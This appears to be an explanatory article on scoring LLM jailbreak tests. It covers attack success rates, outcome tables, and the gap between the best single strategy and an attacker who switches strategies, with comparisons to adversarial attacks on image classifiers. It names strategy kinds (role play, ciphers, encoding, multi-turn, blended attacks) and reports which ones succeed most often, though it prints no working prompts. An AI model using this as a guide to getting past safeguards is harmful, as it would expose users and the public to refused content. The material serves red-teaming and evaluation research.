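# Measuring a language model's robustness against a choice of jailbreak strategies

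## How jailbreak tests are scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies turn it into an assistant by training it further on the kinds of reply they want. As part of this training, developers collect harmful requests and adjust the model until it tends to decline them, often using ratings from people or another model. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced one of the standard jailbreak tests, calls the result a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines to carry it out. Many developers also add filters that screen the model's inputs or outputs. A test result therefore holds only for the setup the tester attacked, whether that was the model alone or the model with filters.

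*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to get past a model's safeguards and draw out content the model would normally refuse to give. The attacker rewords the request or builds a conversation around it, usually without changing the model itself, and the model answers the new version after refusing the plain one.

Developers and outside researchers deliberately look for jailbreaks, a practice called red teaming. A single success proves that a weakness exists, but testers need a success rate to estimate how many other requests would get through or to tell whether an earlier model was any better.

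### The parts of a test

Every jailbreak test has requests, strategies, a target model and a judge. A *request*, also called a behaviour, goal or base prompt, is one harmful task that the model should refuse. A *strategy* is a way of rewording or staging a request to try to get the model to answer it. The *judge* is the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success for the attacker.

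Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, write these parts as a chain. With $q$ for the request, $s$ for the strategy, $M$ for the target model and $J$ for the judge, an attack succeeds when

$$J\big(M(s(q)),\, q\big) = 1.$$

The strategy turns $q$ into a new prompt $s(q)$, the model answers that prompt, and the judge compares the answer with the original $q$. The judge does not see $s(q)$, because the rewording may obscure the attacker's aim.

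Judges differ in what they count as a successful jailbreak. Mazeika and colleagues count an answer as a success if the model clearly tried to do the harmful task, even if it did the task badly, because they want to measure the model's safeguards separately from its skill. Other judges look for useful detail, or only for the absence of an apology. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that the choice of criterion can move the score of one strategy, translation into rarely used languages, from 2.7% to 96.0%.

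Xu and colleagues sort 34 published jailbreak strategies into seven kinds. The largest kind, with nine strategies, searches automatically for a prompt that works, guided by signals such as the probabilities the model assigns to words. Other strategies use role play, persuasion, encoding (including ciphers and uncommon languages), rewriting by a second language model, or conversations that approach the harmful task over many turns.

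### Strategies, configurations and tries

A strategy such as "automated rewriting" covers many attacks, which differ in the model that does the rewriting, the instructions it gets and the number of rounds it may take. A strategy with all such settings fixed is a *configuration*. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine configurations of one automated-rewriting strategy, combining three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds. Against Mistral-7B, a small open model, the weakest configuration succeeded on 17% of 100 requests, the strongest on 69%, and the average was about 40%. Reporting 69% for this strategy would describe only its strongest configuration. The configurations also did not all succeed on the same requests.

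The level below the configuration is the *try*, which is one attack submitted to the model together with the model's answer. Tries matter because language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal now and a full answer a minute later.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) of a strategy is the share of requests on which it succeeds, under a stated number of tries. For $n$ requests and up to $K$ tries on each,

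$$\mathrm{ASR}_K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of the } K \text{ tries on request } i \text{ succeeds}\big],$$

where the bracket is worth 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the name is misleading. It suggests a share of attacks, when the usual calculation gives a share of the attacker's goals. A strategy that fails 49 times on a request and succeeds on the fiftieth scores exactly as well on that request as one that succeeds at once.

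The success rate can depend heavily on $K$, the number of tries per request. If each try has a fixed chance $p$ of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is $1-(1-p)^K$. With $p$ at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which a new method had scored 89% and an older one 31%. They found that the new method had drawn 392 answers per request, while the older one had a single answer scored. The two percentages measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

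An attacker may not even need a strategy. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta. With one answer per request, none succeeded. With 100 answers per request, their stricter automated judge found at least one success on half of them, and an informal reading by hand put the figure near 42%. They also changed the settings of two strategies against another model, Vicuna. At first a rewriting strategy, with up to 25 answers per request, beat a fictional-scenario strategy with one answer by 64% to 32%. Under a limit of five answers each, the fictional scenario won by 66% to 16%. (The rewriting strategy also lost four of its five starting points in the change, so the limit on answers need not explain the whole reversal.)

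Maple and colleagues at MLCommons, an industry consortium, compute attack success rate (ASR) as the share of all answers under attack that break the rules, without grouping answers by request. This matches the per-request rate when each request gets exactly one try, but the two can differ widely otherwise.

### The outcome table

Behind a set of success rates there is always a fuller record, the *outcome table*. It has one row per request and one column per strategy, and it marks which attacks succeeded. Here is an invented one, with ten requests and four strategies:

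| Request | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| 2 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| 3 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| 4 | ✓ | ✓ | – | – |
| 5 | ✓ | – | – | ✓ |
| 6 | – | – | ✓ | – |
| 7 | – | – | ✓ | – |
| 8 | – | – | ✓ | ✓ |
| 9 | – | – | – | ✓ |
| 10 | – | – | – | – |
| **ASR** | **50%** | **40%** | **30%** | **30%** |

Each rate is a column count divided by ten. Strategy A succeeds on five requests, B on four, C and D on three each.

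B adds nothing for someone who already has A, because A succeeds on every request that B does. C has a lower rate than B but succeeds on three requests where A fails. C and D have the same rate, but request 8 is the only one on which both succeed. A test report would normally print only the bottom row, and a reader would conclude that B is the second most dangerous strategy.

Suppose that on a different model, A and B succeed on the same requests as before, but C succeeds on requests 1 to 3 and D on requests 2 to 4. None of the four strategies now succeeds on requests 6 to 9, whereas on the first model C or D succeeds on each of them. The bottom row doesn't show this difference, because it is still 50, 40, 30 and 30 percent.

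### The test sets

Much of the later research uses two sets of requests from 2024. While building one of them, HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers. Even the length of answer a tester allowed could change the measured ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that length and supplied a common judge and 510 requests, 400 text-only and 110 with an image. The team wrote the requests by hand, guided by the usage policies of four AI companies, and removed or altered those that many people might make for innocent reasons.

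In a test of 18 strategies against 33 models and defences, every strategy had a low attack success rate on at least one model, and every model did poorly against at least one strategy. This suggests that a model's score depends heavily on which strategies the tester chooses.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) uses a smaller set of 100 harmful requests in ten categories of misuse. Of these, 55 are original, 18 come from an older set, AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench and the competition that preceded it, so results on JailbreakBench and HarmBench are not fully independent. Each harmful request is paired with a harmless one on the same topic, which exposes a model that stays safe by refusing everything. The judge is an open model, Llama-3-70B, whose verdicts matched the majority view of three human experts on about 91% of 300 trial items.

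The first JailbreakBench results have the same problem as the invented table. Against Vicuna, four strategies scored 69%, 80%, 90% and 89%. The best two failed on 10 and 11 of the 100 requests. The percentages don't show whether these were nearly the same requests, which would make them hard for any attacker, or different ones. Chao and colleagues published the prompts, answers and verdicts for each request, so a reader can rebuild the outcome table and check.

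HarmBench soon became part of wider safety testing when *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) used it as one of five benchmarks to compare 24 models. The models in the original papers are now several generations old, and testers have since added new request sets and new ways of reporting results.

Developers can train a model against a public test, which can raise its score without improving its general resistance. The MLCommons benchmark of October 2026 therefore withholds its attacks and publishes results by kind of strategy only as averages over the tested models. It covers 264 requests, eight open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) and eleven reported attacks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% on the plain requests to 18.65% under attack. Role play and ready-made templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, while encoding and several other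 kinds of strategy drew them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Outsiders cannot rebuild the outcome table from these averages, and only auditors and researchers whom MLCommons authorises can see the underlying records.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by a company that tests AI models, also keeps its test items private. It reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model, which is low for the newest models. On requests for help with chemical weapons, it is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, comes closer to measuring what a real attacker faces by estimating the cost of a reliable jailbreak on four leading models. It found no reliable jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated the cost at under $300 each for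 Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The most recent addition, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), combines an adversarial test with four other evaluations in one index and gives credit for answering harmless requests as well as for refusing harmful ones.

Most of these numbers describe a single strategy, a single attempt or an average over several strategies, but an attacker has no reason to accept those limits. If role play fails on a request, the attacker can try an encoding, then a long conversation, and needs only one of them to work. The relevant measure for this attacker is the union rate, the share of requests on which at least one available strategy succeeds. Most readers instead remember the best single rate, the ASR of the strategy that does best over the whole set, which is A's 50% in the invented table. Does the best single rate understate the risk from an attacker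 who can choose, and if so, by how much?

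## The best strategy overall and the best strategy for each request

The success rate of the best single strategy can understate that risk. The size of the error depends on how often the strategies succeed on the same requests, and it can be calculated from the outcome table.

Write $y_{is}$ for the entry in the row of request $i$ and the column of strategy $s$. It is 1 if the strategy succeeded on that request and 0 if it failed. With $n$ requests and $m$ strategies, the ASR of one strategy is the average of its column, $\mathrm{ASR}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i y_{is}$. The whole table then has three natural summaries:

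$$\text{mean rate}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\mathrm{ASR}(s)$$

$$\text{best single rate}=\max_{s}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_{is}$$

$$\text{union rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ \max_{s}\ y_{is}$$

The mean rate describes an attacker who picks a strategy at random. The best single rate describes one who uses the best overall strategy on every request. The union rate describes one who can switch strategies.

The formulas for the best single rate and the union rate contain the same two operations in a different order. For the best single rate, the tester averages over requests first and takes the maximum over strategies afterwards. For the union rate, the maximum comes first, inside each row, and the average comes last. In the invented table with strategies A to D, the mean rate is 37.5% and the best single rate is 50%. Going row by row instead, nine of the ten requests have at least one tick, so the union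 rate is 90%. (Researchers who study how to choose among algorithms know the same pair as the single best solver and the virtual best solver.)

### What the published rates allow

A reader who has only the separate success rates can't compute the union rate, but can put limits on it. For any request $i$ and any strategy $s$,

$$y_{is}\ \le\ \max_{s'} y_{is'}\ \le\ \sum_{s'} y_{is'}.$$

The left part holds because no entry exceeds the largest entry in its row. The right part holds because no entry is negative, so the sum of a row is at least its largest entry. Averaging all three terms over the requests turns the first into $\mathrm{ASR}(s)$, the second into the union rate $U$, and the third into the sum of all the success rates. The left part is true of every strategy, so it is true of the best one. And $U$ is a share of requests, so it can't exceed 1. Together,

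$$\max_{s}\mathrm{ASR}(s)\ \le\ U\ \le\ \min\Big(1,\ \sum_{s}\mathrm{ASR}(s)\Big).$$

The union rate equals its lower limit, the best strategy's own success rate, when that strategy succeeds on every request where any other strategy does. It equals the sum of the strategies' success rates when no two strategies succeed on the same request.

These limits are often too wide to be very useful. The four rates in the invented table add up to 150%, so the union rate could be anything from 50% to 100%. It is 90% on the first invented model and 50% on the second, where the strategies succeed only on requests 1 to 5. For a well-defended model, the range is narrower in percentage points but still wide in proportion. Four strategies that each succeed on 5% of requests may together succeed on anywhere from 5% to 20%.

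Maple and colleagues, in their study of attack configurations, compute the same three summaries, which they call Mean ASR, Best ASR and Union Coverage. They also measure how far the best configuration exceeds a typical one by dividing the difference between the best and mean rates by the best rate. For the invented table, this gives (50 − 37.5)/50, or 0.25. A high value shows that a headline rate is unusual for its kind of attack, but the calculation doesn't account for overlap, so both invented models score 0.25.

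### Tries as another kind of choice

The rate of success within $K$ tries, $\mathrm{ASR}_K$, is a union rate whose columns are repeated tries of one strategy, because the tester takes the maximum over the tries on each request and then averages over requests.

A fair comparison between one strategy and several also needs equal numbers of tries. If a tester gives strategies A, B, C and D three tries each on every request, the share of requests on which any of them succeeds reflects twelve tries, while A's rate reflects only three. A might have gained as much from nine more tries. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives separate formulas for success averaged over tries, success on any of $N$ tries, and success with any of $V$ attack variants.

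*The Great Pretender* (2026) uses the opposite convention and counts a request as broken only if all $k$ tries succeed, which measures whether an attack works dependably. The two conventions can give very different results. If each try on a request has an independent 50% chance of success, there is about a 94% chance that at least one of four tries succeeds and about a 6% chance that all four do. The first figure is the relevant one for an attacker who needs a harmful answer only once.

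### The same problem with image classifiers

Researchers studying image classifiers faced this choice of summary some years before jailbreaks existed. An image classifier is a program that assigns a label, such as "cat", to a picture. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Researchers usually limit the alteration, for example by allowing no pixel to change by more than 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255. An attack is a program that searches within that limit for an alteration that causes a wrong label.

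The standard measure of an image classifier's robustness is *robust accuracy*, the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. In practice, testers run some attacks and count the pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under all of them. Pictures correspond to requests and attacks to strategies, so robust accuracy against a set of attacks is 100% minus the union rate, if pictures that the classifier mislabels without any attack count as successes for the attacker.

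Papers in this field used to list an error rate for each attack and compare defences by the highest. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a note on a software library for such tests, objected that the highest rate can be wrong by almost any amount. Suppose there are $n$ pictures and $n$ attacks, and attack 1 works only on picture 1, attack 2 only on picture 2, and so on. Every attack then has an error rate of $1/n$, but every picture has an attack that works on it. With a thousand pictures, the highest listed rate would be 0.1%, even though an attacker who chose the right attack for each picture could fool the classifier every time.

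Goodfellow's remedy was *attack bundling*, in which the tester runs every attack on every picture, keeps the most successful result for each picture, and then averages these results. The bundled error rate is the union rate. It is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve, since a new attack may succeed on pictures where all the tested attacks failed.

The limiting case proves that the best single rate can mislead badly, but not that it usually does. Goodfellow's own demonstration suggests that it doesn't. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, he combined a 40-step attack, a 1,000-step attack and random noise. The combination was "just slightly stronger" than the 1,000-step attack alone. Restarting the attacks from several points made it stronger still, but that is more like giving a jailbreak strategy more tries than adding a new strategy.

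Bundling also assumes that the attacker can try several attacks on one input and see which works. Goodfellow lists cases where this assumption fails. A service may ban accounts that appear to be experimenting, a classifier with random behaviour may not repeat its mistake, and an attacker may have too little time. An attacker with a private copy of the model can avoid the ban by experimenting on the copy, and can average over repeated runs to deal with randomness.

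### Pictures that resist everything or nothing

Goodfellow's attacks all searched within one kind of limit. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) studied attackers who can choose among different kinds of alteration, such as faint noise spread over the picture, strong noise on a few pixels, or a small rotation. They defined one error rate averaged over the kinds of alteration and another against an attacker who picks the worst kind for each picture.

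For classifiers that Tramèr and Boneh trained to resist every kind of noise in the test, average accuracy across the kinds was close to accuracy against an attacker who chooses the noise for each picture. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, one such classifier had an accuracy of 64.1% averaged over two kinds of noise and 61.1% against the attacker who chooses. Tramèr and Boneh concluded that most pictures resist all the kinds or none of them. A classifier trained against only one kind had 16.4% accuracy against the attacker who chooses, but the unfamiliar noise alone had already reduced its accuracy to about 19%, so choosing for each picture lowered it by only two or three more points.

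The union rate over separate attacks can be well below the success rate of an attacker who combines them. In a further experiment, Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker blend two kinds of alteration, for instance half the permitted rotation with half the permitted noise. Against an MNIST classifier trained on both kinds, accuracy fell from 83.8% when the attacker had to choose one kind per picture to 62.6% when blends were allowed. In an outcome table, a combination of two strategies needs its own column, because its results can't be inferred from the columns for the two strategies alone.

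### Reporting by example

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, made the row-by-row calculation a standing recommendation. With $a(x)$ for picture $x$ after attack $a$, and $f$ worth 1 if the classifier still gets the label right and 0 otherwise, they ask for

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \min_{a} f(a(x))\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \min_{a}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x)).$$

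Here the attacker wants low accuracy, so a minimum takes the place of the maximum.

Their second reason for the recommendation is that accuracy against the whole set of attacks puts defences on one scale. If one defence does better against attack X and another against attack Y, a reader who sees a table of separate rates may conclude that each has its strengths, even if X is so weak that no attacker would use it.

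Carlini and colleagues also concede that in practice the worst single attack often comes very close to the per-example result. This concession should carry as much weight as Goodfellow's limiting case. The limiting case shows that the best single rate is not guaranteed to be near the union rate, while the concession, from people who had broken many defences, is evidence that the gap was usually small for the attacks and classifiers of the time. A likely reason is that many of those attacks searched the same small region around the same picture for the same kind of mistake, so any competent attack would find an easy mistake if the region contained one. Carlini and colleagues also warn in the guide that running several nearly identical attacks adds little, and that no attack is strongest on every model.

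### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, reported large-scale results for AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two use the gradient to calculate, at each step, which small change would most increase the classifier's error, and they differ mainly in how they measure error. A third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that help, using only the classifier's output scores. A picture counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

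Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Of the 49 with no random component, 13 lost more than 10 percentage points of robust accuracy and 8 lost more than 30. These falls are relative to the figures in the original papers, many of which had used weak or badly tuned attacks. They can't be put down to choosing an attack for each picture. For that, the right comparison is between AutoAttack and its own strongest component. Four of the classifiers illustrate the range, with robust accuracy in percent (lower means a stronger attack):

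| Classifier | Gradient, standard error measure | Gradient, new error measure | FAB | Square | All four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A typical case | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Largest gain from combining | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Random search strongest | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| One attack almost useless | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |

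The strongest single attack came within 2.2 points of the combined figure on all 46 classifiers in the main results, and within half a point on 39 of them. Carlini and colleagues' concession therefore holds up well for these classifiers.

The strongest attack varied, however. The gradient attack with the new error measure was usually strongest on colour photographs, and Square Attack was strongest on the handwritten digits. A tester who chose one attack in advance could have fallen short of the strongest by up to 12 points with the new gradient attack, 59 with FAB, 70 with Square Attack and 89 with the standard gradient attack.

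To know the best single rate on a given model, a tester has to run every attack on every picture. The tester can then calculate the union rate from the same results, which is a good reason to report it even where the gap between the two rates turns out to be small.

The gap was somewhat larger for some classifiers with a random component. In nine tests of such classifiers, combining the attacks lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 to 3.8 points more than the strongest single attack did.

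### RobustBench and tailored attacks

A fixed set of attacks makes a convenient common standard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public ranking of defended classifiers tested with AutoAttack, and the ranking soon held more than 120 evaluations. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the pictures that the earlier ones failed to break. This saves computing time and still finds every picture that at least one of the attacks breaks. But it doesn't show whether the later attacks would also have broken the pictures they skipped, so the outcome table stays incomplete.

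Developers might also fit a defence to a standard test, deliberately or by accident, so that it stops these four attacks and little else. Croce and colleagues therefore also accept results from adaptive attacks, which a tester tailors to a particular defence. They print both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest accuracy anyone has found. For the top three entries in their 2021 CIFAR-10 ranking, the extra attacks changed the accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

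Another entry shows that AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. One defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.50%, and Square Attack was much more effective against this defence than the gradient attacks. That is suspicious, because an attack with access to the classifier's internals should beat one without it. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached.

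The ranking also excludes some classifiers because standard attacks tend to fail on them even though they are no safer. Classifiers with random behaviour are one such group, so a language model that chooses its words partly at random would also be excluded.

### MultiRobustBench

RobustBench scores each defence under one kind of limit at a time. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended classifiers against 180 attacks, covering nine types at 20 strengths each. The types include colour shifts, small pixel displacements, changes to the compressed image file and three kinds of pixel noise.

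Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues divide each accuracy by a reference value. For a classifier $h$ and an attack $P$, the *competitiveness ratio* is

$$\mathrm{CR}(h,P)=100\times\frac{\mathrm{acc}(h,P)}{\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)},$$

where $\mathrm{acc}(h,P)$ is the accuracy of $h$ under the attack and $\mathrm{acc}^{*}(P)$ is the best accuracy that any classifier could reach under it. They estimate the second value by training a small network against that attack alone. A defence then gets one score for its average ratio over the attacks and another for its lowest.

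The best average score was 67.76, while the best worst-case score, from a different defence, was 3.30. The gap is partly due to the severity of the test, since no defence had been trained against all the attacks and the strongest settings went well beyond what most had been trained for. Still, the averages alone would not show that each of the 16 defences had an attack that nearly always beat it.

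Dai and colleagues average over pictures first and then take the lowest ratio for any attack, so their "worst case" is like the best single rate, not a union rate. Applied to the invented jailbreak table without the reference values, their method would give the model a worst-case score of 50%, which is its resistance to strategy A. Taking the worst result for each request before averaging would give 10%.

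The paper avoids the union because a single attack that no known defence can withstand would give every defence a very low score, making the ranking uninformative. Dividing by the best achievable accuracy corrects for this. That makes sense for ranking defences, but the failure of other models doesn't make a user of this one any safer.

In this test, the distinction makes little difference when the ratio is very low. The reference accuracy can't exceed 100%, so a ratio of 3.30 means that the classifier kept at most 3.3% accuracy against its worst attack. An attacker who chose a separate attack for each picture could lower that by at most 3.3 percentage points.

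### What carries over to language models

The definitions, the limits on the union rate and the point about hindsight apply to any outcome table, whatever its rows and columns stand for. The experiment with blended attacks also has a counterpart in jailbreaking, since an attacker can put an encoded request inside a role play. A chatbot user sees each answer before trying again, so Goodfellow's main assumption usually holds, at least until the provider blocks the account.

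Image researchers limit how much an attacker may change a picture, but jailbreak researchers almost always leave the prompt unrestricted. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that image researchers needed the limit because if an attacker could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the label "dog" would be correct. Jailbreak researchers have no comparable reason to restrict the prompt, because a harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt looks like.

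Under a fixed limit, a classifier has one true robust accuracy, even if nobody can compute it. Attacks give upper bounds on that value, and for some classifiers mathematical proofs give lower bounds. A jailbreak test has no agreed set of prompts over which to define such a value, so its union rate depends on which strategies were tested. Adding strategies can only raise the rate or leave it unchanged. Two laboratories can compare their union rates only if they used the same list of strategies or a similar one.

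Researchers don't even agree on which strategies belong on the list. Rando and colleagues give the example of an attacker who supplies a harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. The output is harmful, but the attacker already had the text.

Success is also harder to establish. A program can check an image classifier's answer against the correct label, but a jailbreak test needs a judge, and judges make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that the HarmBench judge was right only 45% of the time on answers that one small Llama model gave to direct requests, and 58% of the time on answers from a larger Gemma model. Such errors especially affect a union rate, because one false success anywhere in a request's row marks that request as broken. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about picking the best of many answers. Judges can also miss harmful answers. Rando and colleagues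 note that a defence that filters outputs with something similar to the judge can get a near-perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that the judge also misses.

The small gaps found with image classifiers may not appear with language models. Most of AutoAttack's components search for the same kind of mistake in the same small region, whereas role play, ciphers and long conversations work on a language model in quite different ways. Rando and colleagues also observe that the strongest jailbreaks often come from people rather than automated search. These differences are a reason to expect larger gaps. However, requests may differ in how firmly the model refuses them, so that almost any strategy works on some and none works on others, much as Tramèr and Boneh found with images, which would keep the gaps small. Both effects are mathematically possible, and only outcome tables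 from real language models can show which is stronger.

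## How much more a choice of jailbreaks achieves

The gap between the union rate and the best single rate is usually much larger for language models than for image classifiers, where AutoAttack's strongest component came within 2.2 percentage points of the combined result. On small open language models, an attacker who could switch between strategies or configurations had a success rate 18 to 37 points higher than the best single one. On three commercial models from 2023, one strategy already succeeded on at least 84% of requests, and the gap was 3 to 16 points.

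### The measured gaps

The earliest of these figures come from *Jailbroken* by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023). They tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 requests taken or adapted from the two companies' red teaming. Each model answered once per strategy and request, without randomness in its choice of words. They read the answers themselves and counted any on-topic answer as a success, whatever its quality. They also reported an "adaptive attack", which succeeds on a request if any of 28 strategies does, so its success rate is the union rate. They then ran the three strongest strategies on 317 further requests that they had not looked at while designing the attacks.

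In their study of attack configurations, Maple and colleagues compared versions of one strategy at a time. Besides the nine configurations of automated rewriting, they tested 36 configurations of an encoding strategy, in which the attacker teaches the model a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. Both tests used 100 HarmBench requests, the HarmBench judge and small open models.

In *Blind, Not Weak*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the most varied set of attacks. They disguised 100 HarmBench requests in eleven ways, five in text and six as pictures, and sent them to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model that accepts images. The model answered each disguised request once, again without randomness, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers. They repeated the test with five different guards, which are separate programs that screen a prompt before it reaches the model.

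The last column of the table is $(U-b)/(1-b)$, where $b$ is the highest success rate of any single attack and $U$ is the union rate. This is the share of the best attack's failures on which some other attack succeeded. It uses the rounded rates, so it is approximate where $b$ is high.

| Study | Model | Requests | Attacks compared | Best single rate | Union rate | Gap (points) | Failures recovered |
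|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4 | 32 | 28 strategies | 94% | 100% | 6 | 100% |
| Wei and colleagues | Claude v1.3 | 32 | 28 strategies | 84% | 100% | 16 | 100% |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 32 | 28 strategies | 97% | 100% | 3 | 100% |
| Wei and colleagues | GPT-4 | 317 | 3 strategies | 93% | 96% | 3 | 43% |
| Wei and colleagues | Claude v1.3 | 317 | 3 strategies | 89% | 99% | 10 | 91% |
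| Maple and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 100 | 9 rewriting configurations | 69% | 88% | 19 | 61% |
| Maple and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 9 rewriting configurations | 75% | 93% | 18 | 72% |
| Maple and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 100 | 36 encoding configurations | 81% | 100% | 19 | 100% |
| Maple and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 36 encoding configurations | 52% | 85% | 33 | 69% |
| Maple and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 36 encoding configurations | 17% | 43% | 26 | 31% |
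| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no guard | 100 | 11 disguises | 59% | 89% | 30 | 73% |
| Zhang and colleagues | with WildGuard | 100 | 11 disguises | 45% | 77% | 32 | 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | with LlamaGuard-3 | 100 | 11 disguises | 36% | 66% | 30 | 47% |
| Zhang and colleagues | with Qwen3Guard | 100 | 11 disguises | 41% | 75% | 34 | 58% |
| Zhang and colleagues | with ThinkGuard | 100 | 11 disguises | 42% | 79% | 37 | 64% |
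| Zhang and colleagues | with GuardReasoner | 100 | 11 disguises | 61% | 84% | 23 | 59% |

The rows are not independent evidence, because the last six share one model and one set of requests, and all the rows from 2026 use requests from HarmBench.

Zhang and colleagues instead emphasise how far the mean rate understates what an attacker can achieve. In their tests, the union rate is about four times the mean rate, but only 1.4 to 1.9 times the best single rate. A claim that ordinary reporting misses most of the danger may therefore depend on which of these two baselines it uses.

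### When one strategy succeeds almost everywhere

A choice of strategies can improve on the best single strategy only on the requests where that strategy fails. The strongest strategy against GPT-4 succeeded on 30 of the 32 requests, and switching strategies added the other two. On Claude v1.3, switching added five. These counts are too small for a precise estimate, so the larger set of 317 requests is better evidence.

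On that set, only two of the three strategies worked on Claude, with success rates of 87% and 89%. If the two failed independently, about 1.4% of requests (13% of 11%) would resist both. About 1% did, so their failures overlapped about as much as chance would predict. On GPT-4, the three strategies succeeded on 93%, 86% and 86% of requests. If they failed independently, fewer than one of the 317 requests would resist all three, but about a dozen did, so their failures overlapped more than chance would predict.

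The small gaps are also partly due to how Wei and colleagues built their strongest attacks. Three of the 28 strategies combined several simpler ones in a single prompt. Without those three, the best single strategy would have succeeded on 75% of the 32 requests for GPT-4 and 59% for Claude. Combining strategies puts many successes in one column of the outcome table that might otherwise have been spread over several. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the model is hard to attack, since someone may already have combined the strategies.

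### Middling strategies

The rewriting results of Maple and colleagues show how the gap changes as a strategy gets stronger. These are the best and union rates across their three sets of instructions, after one, two and three rounds:

| Rounds | Mistral-7B, best | Mistral-7B, union | Gap | Qwen3-0.6B, best | Qwen3-0.6B, union | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 48% | 24 | 35% | 66% | 31 |
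| 2 | 47% | 75% | 28 | 61% | 88% | 27 |
| 3 | 69% | 88% | 19 | 75% | 93% | 18 |

After one round on Mistral-7B, switching between sets of instructions doubled the success rate. After three rounds, switching raised it by about a quarter, because the best set of instructions already succeeded more often, which left less room for improvement.

These unions are close to what we would expect if the three sets of instructions succeeded independently. On Mistral-7B, multiplying their failure rates gives expected unions of 49%, 79% and 93%, and the measured unions were 48%, 75% and 88%. The instructions could be exploiting different weaknesses. But an automated rewriter may write something different on each run, so running the best instructions three times might have produced some of the same gain, just as Nguyen and colleagues broke half of their requests by repeating them unaltered.

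Repetition is a less likely explanation for the gap of 30 points on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because without randomness the same prompt should get much the same answer. When Zhang and colleagues reran their tests of the guards on this model, the union rates moved by at most 8 points. The eleven disguises had individual success rates between 1% and 59%. If their outcomes had been unrelated, the union would have been about 97%, leaving two or three requests that failed with every disguise. The measured union was 89%, which left 11. Some requests are evidently harder than others, as Tramèr and Boneh found with pictures, but the strategies still differed enough on this model to leave a large gap.

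Larger commercial models showed the same pattern. In *Plentiful Jailbreaks with String Compositions*, Huang (2024) tested models from the Claude and GPT-4o families on the 320 requests in HarmBench's test set, using 20 transformations of the text, such as ciphers, respellings and changes of format. Each model answered each transformed request once, without randomness, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers. Many transformations did poorly by themselves, but on every model, the share of requests for which at least one transformation succeeded was significantly higher than the success rate of any single transformation. Huang concluded that the transformations often exploit different weaknesses, rather than all exploiting one that a developer could fix once.

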